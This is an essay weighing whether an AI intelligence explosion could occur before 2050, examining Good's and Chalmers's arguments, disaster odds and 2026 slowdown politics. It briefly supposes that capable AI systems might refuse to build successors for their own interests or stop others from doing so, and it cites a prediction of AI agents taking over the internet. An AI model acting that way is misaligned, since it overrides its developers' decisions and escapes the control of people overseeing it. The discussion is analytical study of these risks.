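# Whether an intelligence explosion before 2050 is plausible, and what it depends on

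## What an intelligence explosion is, and the argument for one before 2050

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing AI research. The acceleration must be large enough that years of advances arrive within months or less. Human researchers improve AI by inventing training methods, writing software and running experiments. If AI systems take over that work, each improved system can help build the next one, and progress may speed up as the systems get better. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether this feedback loop would be strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, and whether one could happen before 1 January 2050.

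Progress in AI comes mostly from better software and more compute, meaning the computing hardware in use. Developers use training compute to make a model, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run finished models. Better software raises algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods match last year's best model with a tenth of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold. The generation time is how long one round of the loop takes, from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build.

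### Good's argument and its gap

The statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outperforms even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

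Good's premises establish that the machine could design a better one, but not how much better, how long the design would take, or whether the successor could improve on itself by the same margin. The improvements could keep getting smaller or slower, which would satisfy both premises without producing an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and argue that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some part of the feedback loop becomes a bottleneck. Good's argument also starts from a machine that already exists, and doesn't show that anyone could build it. Good thought that building it would take a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both.

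### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in premises, so that an opponent has to pick the one to deny. In his terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

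1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

So superintelligence will exist before too long, absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that stops AI from being built or improved when it otherwise could be, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build it. The first two premises rest on the existence of human brains and on how easily people usually improve a technology once they have it.

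Chalmers uses Good's reasoning in the third premise, which he supports with a proof by induction. The first AI+ system is more intelligent than its maker by some amount. If every system that exceeds its maker by at least that amount can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same amount, then enough successors will lead to superintelligence. This condition depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

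The argument depends almost entirely on that thesis. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. In Chalmers's example of how the thesis might fail, a 10% increase leads to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Intelligence keeps rising, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers notes that the thesis needs to hold for only a hundred or so generations, if that is enough to reach superintelligence.

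The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Chalmers has not shown the thesis to be true and that he conflates intelligence with the ability to design things, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper. Chalmers has a fair answer to the second objection. His argument does not need the word "intelligence" if growth in some ability, such as programming, brings at least proportionate growth in the power to create systems with more of it, and if the abilities people care about rise along with it. This version suits current AI rather well, since researchers already track capability without a theory of intelligence. They use scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled humans' working time, that a system completes half the time. But the first objection still stands,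 because how much gains in programming ability lead to further gains is an empirical question that more careful definitions cannot settle.

Chalmers's argument also allows for an intelligence explosion well after 2050. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His premises would all hold if AI arrived in 2040, AI+ in 2060 and AI++ in 2080. He said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades of his writing, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

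The clause "absent defeaters" causes a similar difficulty. It is reasonable in an argument about what technology makes possible. But a forecast of an intelligence explosion before 2050 would be wrong if a war or a ban stopped the work until then, so the estimate has to include the chance of either.

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, 2012) lists factors that could delay or hasten the first human-level AI. Its "speed bumps" are an end to Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power), the depletion of easy discoveries, societal collapse, and disinclination to build such AI. Its "accelerators" are more hardware, better algorithms, massive datasets, progress in psychology and neuroscience, faster science, economic incentives, and the incentive to get there first. Most of these factors also matter after human-level AI arrives. The depletion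 of easy discoveries probably matters more then, because faster research uses them up faster.

### The short argument for mid-century

The argument in popular writing is much shorter. Its premises are that civilisation will probably not collapse, that nothing is special about the human level of intelligence, and that hardware and software will keep improving. The conclusion is that machines will overtake people, probably by the middle of the century, and that an intelligence explosion will follow.

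The argument in this exact form seems to have no single author. Sam Harris gives a version without a date in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015), where people need only keep producing better computers, and will do so unless something destroys them first. In a talk summarised by the Future of Life Institute, he adds that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. A review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on the website Fourmilab gives a fuller list of exceptions, which includes a physical limit on the growth of computing, a collapse, and a deliberate decision to give the technology up. However, the review considers the whole twenty-first century, not just the years before 2050.

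In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) comes closest to arguing for an intelligence explosion before 2050. He estimated the human brain's processing power at between 100 million and 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). If computing power doubled every two years, the best supercomputer would pass the upper figure before 2019. It was harder to predict when the software would arrive, but Bostrom argued that neuroscientists might learn enough about the brain for engineers to copy its methods. He concluded that human-level AI within fifty years was a possibility to take seriously.

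If all of this is right, AI will get better, perhaps enormously better, but progress won't necessarily speed up. Bostrom calculated that if computer speed simply keeps doubling every two years after AI reaches the human level, machines will think more than a hundred times as fast as people within fourteen years. The world would be very different, but the doubling time would still be two years. An explosion also needs a feedback loop strong enough that the machines' contribution shortens the time to the next advance. Bostrom allowed that machines might design their successors in ever shorter times, but also that AI research might run into diminishing returns once the easy gains were gone. He saw no clear way to predict which would happen.

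The loop could in principle start without human-level AI. Chalmers points out that a system well below the human level would be enough if it could improve itself or design a better system, and each resulting system could do the same. Cunningham and colleagues discuss a related case, in which AI systems improve rapidly at the narrow work of optimising AI but much more slowly at everything else.

### Three things called by one name

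People often mean different things by an intelligence explosion. The word "singularity", which the novelist Vernor Vinge popularized with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), adds to the confusion. Chalmers distinguishes a loose sense (technological change so fast that nobody can predict its consequences), a core sense (Good's recursive process) and a strict sense (speed and intelligence going to infinity). For the question of 2050, it helps to separate faster progress, self-sustaining acceleration and a mathematical singularity.

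Faster progress is the most modest of them. If AI systems take over research and do it ten times as fast, five years of advances take six months. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims a similar speedup for technology in general, saying that AI that can substitute for human researchers would bring a century of progress in a decade. Progress might then hold its new pace or slow down again. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) would still count a big enough speedup as an explosion, which seems right, since years of advances would have arrived in months.

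Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if human researchers and computing hardware stop growing. Under a test from Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration is self-sustaining if, with those inputs fixed, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of new improvements by more than 1%. Each doubling then comes sooner than the one before. If the flow rises by exactly 1%, growth is steady and exponential, and if it rises by less, growth gradually dies out. By their rough estimate, the feedback loop in 2026 is too weak to pass the test, though it is getting stronger. Passing would not guarantee an explosion, because the strength of the loop can change as it runs, and a slight acceleration could end before it had compressed much progress into a short time.

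A growth model has a mathematical singularity if a quantity in it reaches infinity at a finite date. Chalmers quotes an early calculation by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI systems do the work of speeding up the computers they run on. Computing speed doubles every two years as the AI systems experience time, so the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, then six months, then three months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

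Nobody expects growth to become literally infinite. Finite energy is enough to rule that out, and Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* adds that there is no known theoretical basis for expecting it, since almost nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. These are good objections to infinite growth, but only weak ones to rapid growth that stays finite. If growth followed Yudkowsky's series for five doublings and then stopped, speed would still have risen 32-fold in under four years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case, so their bar is far higher than that of Davidson and colleagues.

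### Three routes

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways an explosion could happen, depending on which parts of AI development machines take over. Each adds a feedback loop to the one before.

| Route | What AI improves | Main delay in each round | Odds that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | Training algorithms, data and other software | About three months, to train a new leading model | About 50% |
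| Software with chip design | Software and the quality of chips | Many months, to bring new technology into factories and produce a stock of chips | About 75% |
| The whole chain | Software, the quality of chips and their quantity, with robots building factories | Years, to build new factories | About 90% |

They expect AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. Chip design depends more on specialists' personal knowledge and on physical experiments. Chip production needs advanced robots and probably comes last. The odds are the authors' judgments of what would happen once AI has fully automated the work in question, and they leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. The data behind the software odds vary widely enough to allow either answer.

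If the software route failed, an intelligence explosion could still happen through the slower routes, but it would take longer. The roughly twenty-three years between the end of 2026 and 2050 leave room for about ninety rounds of three months each, but only seven or eight of three years each. The deadline is therefore tightest for the route most likely to accelerate eventually. AI might shorten the delays, though, and a software loop that stalled would still leave better AI to do design work for the slower routes.

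### Six assumptions, and the meaning of "plausible"

The case for an explosion before 2050 comes down to six assumptions.

1. No collapse or halt. No catastrophe and no deliberate decision stops AI development for long enough to push an explosion past the deadline.
2. The human level is reachable and is no limit. People can build human-level AI, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled human across nearly all domains, and AI can go well beyond that.
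3. Hardware grows. Developers keep getting more compute, from better chips or simply from more of them.
4. Software improves. Algorithmic efficiency keeps rising.
5. Gains outpace diminishing returns. Each improvement adds more to the power of AI to do research than the next improvement costs in extra difficulty. The usual measure is the returns to research effort, or r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.
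6. No other input holds research back. Experimental compute, data or human judgment could each become the bottleneck. How badly depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another; below 1, the scarcer input holds everything back.

The short mid-century argument consists of the first four. Good takes the fifth and sixth for granted when he writes "unquestionably", and most of the serious disagreement is about those two. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* tries to refute an earlier list of possible bottlenecks by Anders Sandberg. Several of them fall under the sixth, including experimentation, bandwidth and the delay that the speed of light imposes on signals.

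Some of the six assumptions matter more for one route, or one kind of explosion, than for another. A single large jump in the pace of research could fit years of research into months even if returns diminished straight afterwards, so the fifth assumption matters most for lasting acceleration. If software progress alone can drive an explosion, hardware may have to grow only until AI can do the research.

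An intelligence explosion before 2050 is plausible if its probability is too large to ignore, even if that probability doesn't exceed one half. Chalmers similarly argues that even a small chance deserves thought because the stakes are so high.

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen estimated the chance of a Singularity by multiplying the chance of human-level AI within a century, the chance that such AI would then rapidly improve itself, and the chance that the result would transform the world. He thought a moderate person might put each of the first two between 20% and 80% and the last between 30% and 80%, which gives a product between roughly 1% and 50%. For the most extreme sceptic he would still call reasonable, the product is 0.2%, and he regarded even that as close to a serious possibility.

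Nielsen's figures don't apply directly to 2050, because his ranges reflect how little anybody understood about intelligence and a century is much longer than the time left. His point about confidence still applies, which is that a sceptic who puts the chance far below 1% needs a strong reason to think at least one of the steps will fail. Nielsen suspected that much of the scorn for the idea came from its sounding like science fiction rather than from any such reason.

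## First assumption: no collapse and no deliberate halt

The first assumption is that no defeater holds up AI development for too long. Chalmers classifies defeaters by starting from the observation that people will do something if they are able to, want to enough and are in reasonably favourable circumstances. So if people could build more capable AI but don't, the cause is either their circumstances or their motives.

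Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a disaster or a lack of resources. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, where the people who could build the next system choose not to, and active prevention, where others use legal, financial or military means to stop them. Either kind can occur before human-level AI, just after it, or between there and superintelligence. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were more likely, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any.

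Chalmers gave no probabilities for disasters. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that people might destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before getting that far, Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and did not elaborate. This assumption covers sudden shocks and deliberate decisions. Ordinary limits on chips, power and money affect how fast hardware grows, so they fall under the third assumption.

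### The chance of a disaster

If a disaster has the same chance p of happening every year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. About eight years remain before 2035 and about twenty-three before 2050.

| Yearly risk | Chance before 2035 | Chance before 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 20.6% |

Published estimates for nuclear war span this whole range. In 2008 the engineer Martin Hellman estimated a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5% that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war, which comes to 0.5% to 11% over twenty-three years. In 2019 Luisa Rodriguez, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters. She estimated a yearly risk of about 1.1% for any nuclear war and about 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia, or roughly 22%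 and 8% before 2050.

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but if the yearly risk had been 1% throughout, the chance of getting through those eighty-one years would still have been about 44%. A steady risk of 3% looks less likely, because the chance would then have been only about 8%. The record is therefore evidence against the highest estimates of the risk, but we can't use it to choose among the lower ones.

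Marco Marani and colleagues studied four centuries of epidemics and estimated in a 2021 paper that the yearly chance of a pandemic as severe as the 1918 influenza was between 0.3% and 1.9%, depending on the period. But that influenza did not stop industrial or scientific progress, and many possible nuclear wars would not stop it either. A limited exchange between two countries with no leading AI companies could kill millions of people and leave the leading companies elsewhere, their data centres and their suppliers working.

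Estimates for much larger disasters are a better guide. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and 80 experts, most of them specialists in particular catastrophic risks. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023), which reports the results, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of one before 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. For catastrophes caused by nuclear war, the medians were 4% and 8%, and for those caused by engineered pathogens, they were about 0.8% and 3%.

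If the risk is constant, 9% by 2100 is about 0.12% a year, or 2.7% between now and 2050. The experts' 20% is about 0.29% a year, or 6.4% by 2050. The assumption of constant risk is questionable, because a new weapon could concentrate the risk in particular decades and the tools for making dangerous pathogens are getting better. Still, a forecaster would have to disagree strongly with both groups to put the risk before 2050 above 15%.

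Estimates differ much more for the very worst outcomes. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put human extinction before 2100 at 1% and the median expert at 6%. In an informal survey at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks in Oxford, the median answer was 19%. People who attend such a conference probably worry more than most, which explains some of the gap. Karger and colleagues also found that months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to bring the superforecasters and experts closer together. Any of these numbers could well be off by more than a factor of two or three.

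An event could kill a tenth of humanity without ending advanced technology. A pandemic of that size would leave the chip factories standing. A nuclear war between the United States and Russia or China would damage AI far more, because it would hit the countries where most of the leading companies and data centres are. Civilisational collapse, meaning that the world loses the ability to make advanced chips for decades, is therefore less likely than the catastrophe the forecasters considered. A chance of 1% to 5% before 2050 seems about right.

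### Shocks that only cause delay

Most shocks would slow AI without ending it. Whether a delay would prevent an explosion before 2050 depends on when the explosion would otherwise have come. The delay would have to be fifteen years if it was due in 2035, but only two years if it was due in 2048.

A war over Taiwan is the most worrying of these shocks. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and most of its factories are on the island. A blockade or invasion could stop the supply within weeks, and rebuilding most of the world's capacity without Taiwan would probably take five to ten years. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there only in late 2024, even though it was building in peacetime with its own engineers and a working supply chain.

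Even so, chips already in data centres elsewhere would keep running, and researchers could use them to keep improving software, so AI progress would slow but not stop. A war might also lead governments to spend more on military AI, as the Second World War led the United States to spend heavily on the atomic bomb. If the explosion would otherwise have happened by 2035, a Taiwan war that stayed conventional would more likely delay it to the early 2040s than past 2050.

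A pandemic like Covid-19 would probably cause a shorter delay than that. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, while much of the world was in lockdown. AI research needs few people in the same room, and most of the experiments run on computers. A much deadlier pandemic would cause a longer delay if power-station and factory workers stayed at home or died, but in most cases it would still be a matter of years.

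A crash in AI investment is perhaps the most likely shock, and it's easy to underestimate. AI funding fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and each of these "AI winters" lasted for years. The usual comparison, the dot-com crash, is more reassuring because the internet kept growing even though the Nasdaq share index lost more than three quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002.

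The delay could also last longer than the crash itself, because progress depends on how fast compute grows. If developers quadruple their compute every year, they have about a thousand times as much after five years. If a crash cut growth to 40% a year and it stayed there, the same increase would take over twenty years. A crash could therefore do more than a Taiwan war to prevent an explosion before 2050, provided investors stayed away and the explosion needed that much more hardware. Neither condition is very likely to hold for two decades. Investors came back after both AI winters, and cheaper chips and better software would make the next attempt less expensive.

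Someone who expects an explosion in the early 2030s can nearly ignore three-year delays, but they matter more if it is expected in the late 2040s. As a rough calculation, suppose shocks that cause such a delay have a 1% chance of happening each year, and an explosion is equally likely to be due in any of the twenty-three years before 2050. A single delay affects the outcome only if the explosion was due in the last three years, which has a probability of 13%. The chance of a shock before then is about 20%, so the chance that such a delay prevents an explosion before 2050 is less than 3%.

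### A disaster caused by AI

Chalmers allows that artificial systems might themselves cause the disaster that stops progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity before 2100 at about 2%, and the median expert put it at 12%. Subtracting those figures from the chance of an explosion would be a mistake, because many of the scenarios behind them involve AI far beyond the human level. Such AI would probably come from an explosion or something close to one, so the catastrophe would happen too late to prevent it.

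The relevant cases involve weaker systems. AI could help someone make a pathogen, or a group of AI agents could disable the networks and power grids that AI research depends on. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). Repairing the damage from such an event might take months or a few years.

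The political reaction could last much longer. After a disaster that people clearly blamed on AI, voters and governments that had been unwilling to stop AI development might insist on stopping it. This is probably the most plausible way for a small disaster to greatly delay an intelligence explosion, because it would turn a situational defeater (the disaster) into a motivational one (a decision to stop).

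Another motivational defeater could arise without a human decision to halt. Chalmers points out that AI systems more capable than people might not want to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they judged that successors would not serve their interests. They might even prevent others from doing so. A single system that wanted to build better ones could be enough to restart the process, but Chalmers thought this would make a singularity inevitable only if that system came first, since existing, more capable systems might otherwise hold it back. Companies select and train their systems to do the work they're given, including AI research, so a general refusal seems unlikely, though nobody has much evidence about systems that capable.

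### Where deliberate halts stand in late 2026

Calls to slow AI development have come from inside the industry. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers around the world agreed and someone could enforce it (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). Workers at leading AI companies made a similar call that summer (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*).

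A few days later Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that a slower pace was needed, as Isaac reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026).

They endorsed something short of a halt. Amodei wrote that "Progress will still seem fast", and Altman said that pacing doesn't mean stopping, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). However, OpenAI said it would support international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. The agreement had not visibly slowed Anthropic by November, when an independent monitoring group found that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly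 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, made a more targeted proposal. In a white paper, they asked for ways to pause or slow the automation of AI research if necessary, and for governments to get a better view of it, as Olson reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (2026). They also warned that the time to act might run out once an explosion had begun. Such a measure matters more to whether an explosion happens before 2050 than most AI regulation does, because it would act directly on the feedback loop.

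Three serious bills on the most advanced AI models were under discussion in the US Congress in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

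None of them is law. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that eleven other AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse. Control over releases would also leave a large gap, because a company could use an unreleased model for its own research, which is where a software-driven explosion would begin. Limits on capability growth would come closer to stopping one if they covered models that companies keep for themselves.

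A court could in principle order the halt that Congress hasn't. On 12 November Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, which are an unusual legal basis for stopping an industry. Appeals could take years, and a ruling wouldn't bind companies in China.

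China has not agreed to slow down. Its foreign ministry answered Amodei's essay by condemning "fearmongering" and "vicious competition", while calling for cooperation on AI. China objected partly because Amodei also wanted the United States to stop selling it powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, as Stan explained in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). To Beijing, a joint slowdown combined with a chip embargo looks much like a plan to keep China behind. Chinese officials do worry about AI, though. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, according to Castillo and Chan.

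In September the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

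### Whether a halt could last

The main reason to doubt a lasting halt is competition. Chalmers once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might prevent the development of AI because of the risks of an intelligence explosion. They agreed that it wouldn't, because that would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Trump gave much the same reason, "whoever wins AI, wins", when he dismissed calls to intervene in September 2026.

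The argument against a halt is strong for a country stopping alone. It is weaker for two countries stopping together, because each might prefer a joint halt to a race that could end badly for both. A joint halt would depend on whether each country can check that the other has stopped, since a country that suspects secret work has the same reason to carry on as one that knows about it.

Supporters of a halt reply that states have restrained useful or powerful technologies before. Katja Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) collects cases. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and no country seems to be racing to do it. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century. In 1963, John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. These cases show that people don't always build whatever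 they can.

Past limits on technology don't show that a halt on AI would be easy. Cloning people offers little money or military advantage. The nuclear powers stopped testing but kept their weapons, and outsiders can detect a test from its seismic waves. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. AI has worrying similarities to that last case, since it is valuable, useful in war and partly hidden from outsiders.

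The hardware is easier to watch because its supply depends on a few companies, while most software has no comparable bottleneck. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, TSMC makes most of the chips, and a handful of firms supply the memory. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A few governments acting together could track new chips, cap how many went into one project, or cut off the supply.

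But control over chips gets weaker with time. US export controls give China a reason to replace foreign suppliers. According to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the American chips they were still allowed to buy because they were building their own supply, though he thought they were probably many years behind. Chips already sold would also remain in use. And if algorithmic efficiency kept rising, each chip would do more, so a hardware cap that was strict in 2030 might be loose by 2040. A lasting halt would also have to restrain software research, some of which a small group can do without attracting attention.

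Chalmers doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely, but to rule out an explosion before 2050 it only has to succeed until then. A slowdown could be enough. If AI progress ran at half its normal pace from 2027 onwards, an explosion due in 2035 would arrive around 2043, and one due in 2040 would arrive around 2053. A complete five-year pause would delay an explosion due in 2040 to about 2045 at most, and the delay might be shorter if chips and ideas accumulated during the pause.

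The events of 2026 make a slowdown more likely, because company leaders now publicly say they want one and bills in Congress could impose it. These events are much weaker evidence for a fifteen-year halt binding both the United States and China, which would be needed to delay an explosion due in 2035 past 2050. Without a disaster that frightens both governments, the chance of such a halt is probably less than one in ten. A few years of modest regulation might be enough to delay an explosion due in the late 2040s past 2050, and the chance of that could easily be one in three.

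## Second assumption: human-level intelligence is reachable and is not a limit

The second assumption is that people can build human-level AI and that AI can then go well beyond that level. These two claims need separate arguments because a method could reach the human level but go no further. For example, a perfect copy of a human brain would be only as intelligent as the original.

### Reaching the human level

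Chalmers's main argument for human-level AI starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to physical laws. He argues that people will eventually be able to emulate the brain, simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation that behaves like an intelligent person counts as AI, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. He concludes that there will be AI unless something prevents it.

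Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. Denying that the brain is a machine would require a strong form of dualism, in which a nonphysical mind affects behaviour in ways that no artificial system could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this version. The philosopher John Searle accepted that an emulation might behave like a person but denied that it would have a mind. He may be right, but a mindless system that did an AI researcher's job would speed up AI research just as much.

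The emulation argument is good evidence that human-level AI is possible, but it is almost no evidence about whether it will arrive by 2050. In his reply to critics, Chalmers expected people to simulate individual brain cells and their connections by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is a long way from a working simulation.

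Chalmers also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But evolution might have been extraordinarily lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about it will live on such a planet. Our own existence therefore tells us little about how hard the process was. Octopuses are better evidence, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours, but they are far from the human level. Chalmers gives the argument a secondary role because of these doubts.

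Developers of today's AI train neural networks, which are large networks of simple connected units, rather than copying the brain or rerunning evolution. Training adjusts the connections until the network does well on its training tasks. Chalmers listed machine learning among the possible routes, though he wrote in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. That was fair at the time but would be hard to defend today, because neural networks now write software and prove theorems. Their record is much better evidence about whether human-level AI is reachable by 2050 than either of his arguments.

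### Objections from logic, intuition and the meaning of intelligence

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a machine equal to the human mind. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has a true sentence that it cannot prove. Lucas claimed that a person can see that the sentence is true and can therefore do something the machine cannot. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument and suggested that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer can carry out.

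The usual reply is that a person knows the sentence is true only if they know the system is consistent. Consistency may be easy to establish for a simple system, but nobody could be sure of it for a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. Chalmers adds that even if Penrose's theory were right, it wouldn't rule out human-level AI, because engineers could in principle build devices that use the same exotic physical processes as brains.

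Selmer Bringsjord made a related argument, which holds that humans belong to a more powerful class of systems than any ordinary computer. Chalmers found little reason to believe this. He also noted that the class of ordinary computers could include systems with intelligence ranging from that of mice to Einstein's and well beyond.

Finding hard proofs is one of the things computers do best, though they should have been especially bad at it if great mathematics depended on insight that no computer could have. This doesn't refute the logical argument, because Gödel's theorem still limits what any one formal system can prove. But whatever ability Lucas and Penrose thought machines lacked, mathematicians don't seem to need it for the problems they care about most.

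Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on intuition and bodily experience that nobody can write down as rules. Most AI at the time consisted of hand-written rules, and his criticism of that approach was largely right. But as Chalmers replied, a system can be a mechanism without following explicit rules. Neural networks, for example, learn skills that their developers never write down. Chalmers answered similar worries about embodiment and culture by saying that if intelligence needs a body or a society, builders can supply one.

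Others deny that general intelligence is a single thing that a machine could have more or less of. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers such doubts reasonable but grants the concept for the sake of argument, because his case rests on diminishing returns. Loosemore and Goertzel, writing for IEET, concede that no precise measure of intelligence extends beyond humans, but think a rough comparison with mice, like the one Chalmers uses, is enough.

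If intelligence consists of many abilities, AI could be far ahead of people in some and behind in others, which is roughly what has happened. This doesn't prevent an explosion, because Chalmers's argument also works for a single ability such as programming, provided that it is linked to the abilities people care about. The link has to hold for only one type of system. He admits that such links aren't guaranteed and are more plausible for science than for happiness. For an explosion in AI progress, AI research is the ability that has to improve, and it is about as close to programming as any science is.

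### Limits that apply to brains but not to machines

A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. The adult brain runs on about 20 watts, which is already around a fifth of the energy the body uses at rest. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second.

Machines have none of these limits. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre through optical fibre, while the fastest nerve signal takes more than a millisecond to cross a head. These differences don't make the data centre more intelligent, and brains still do many things with far less energy and experience than computers need. But designers can make machines larger and faster in ways that evolution couldn't make brains.

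There is also no evolutionary reason for people to be as intelligent as possible. Natural selection favours intelligence only as long as its benefits to an animal's offspring outweigh its drawbacks, which for humans include a need for more food, dangerous births and long childhoods. In evolutionary terms, people probably started building civilisations soon after they became capable of it. Even Drew McDermott, a sceptic about the singularity, thought it would be surprising if the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation were also the maximum possible.

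Human intelligence might also be a local maximum, where higher intelligence is possible but every small change to the design makes it worse. Chalmers replies that there are so many ways to vary a design that at least one would probably improve it. Designers can also jump straight to a very different design if they see that it would be better. Evolution can't do this, because every animal along the way has to survive and reproduce.

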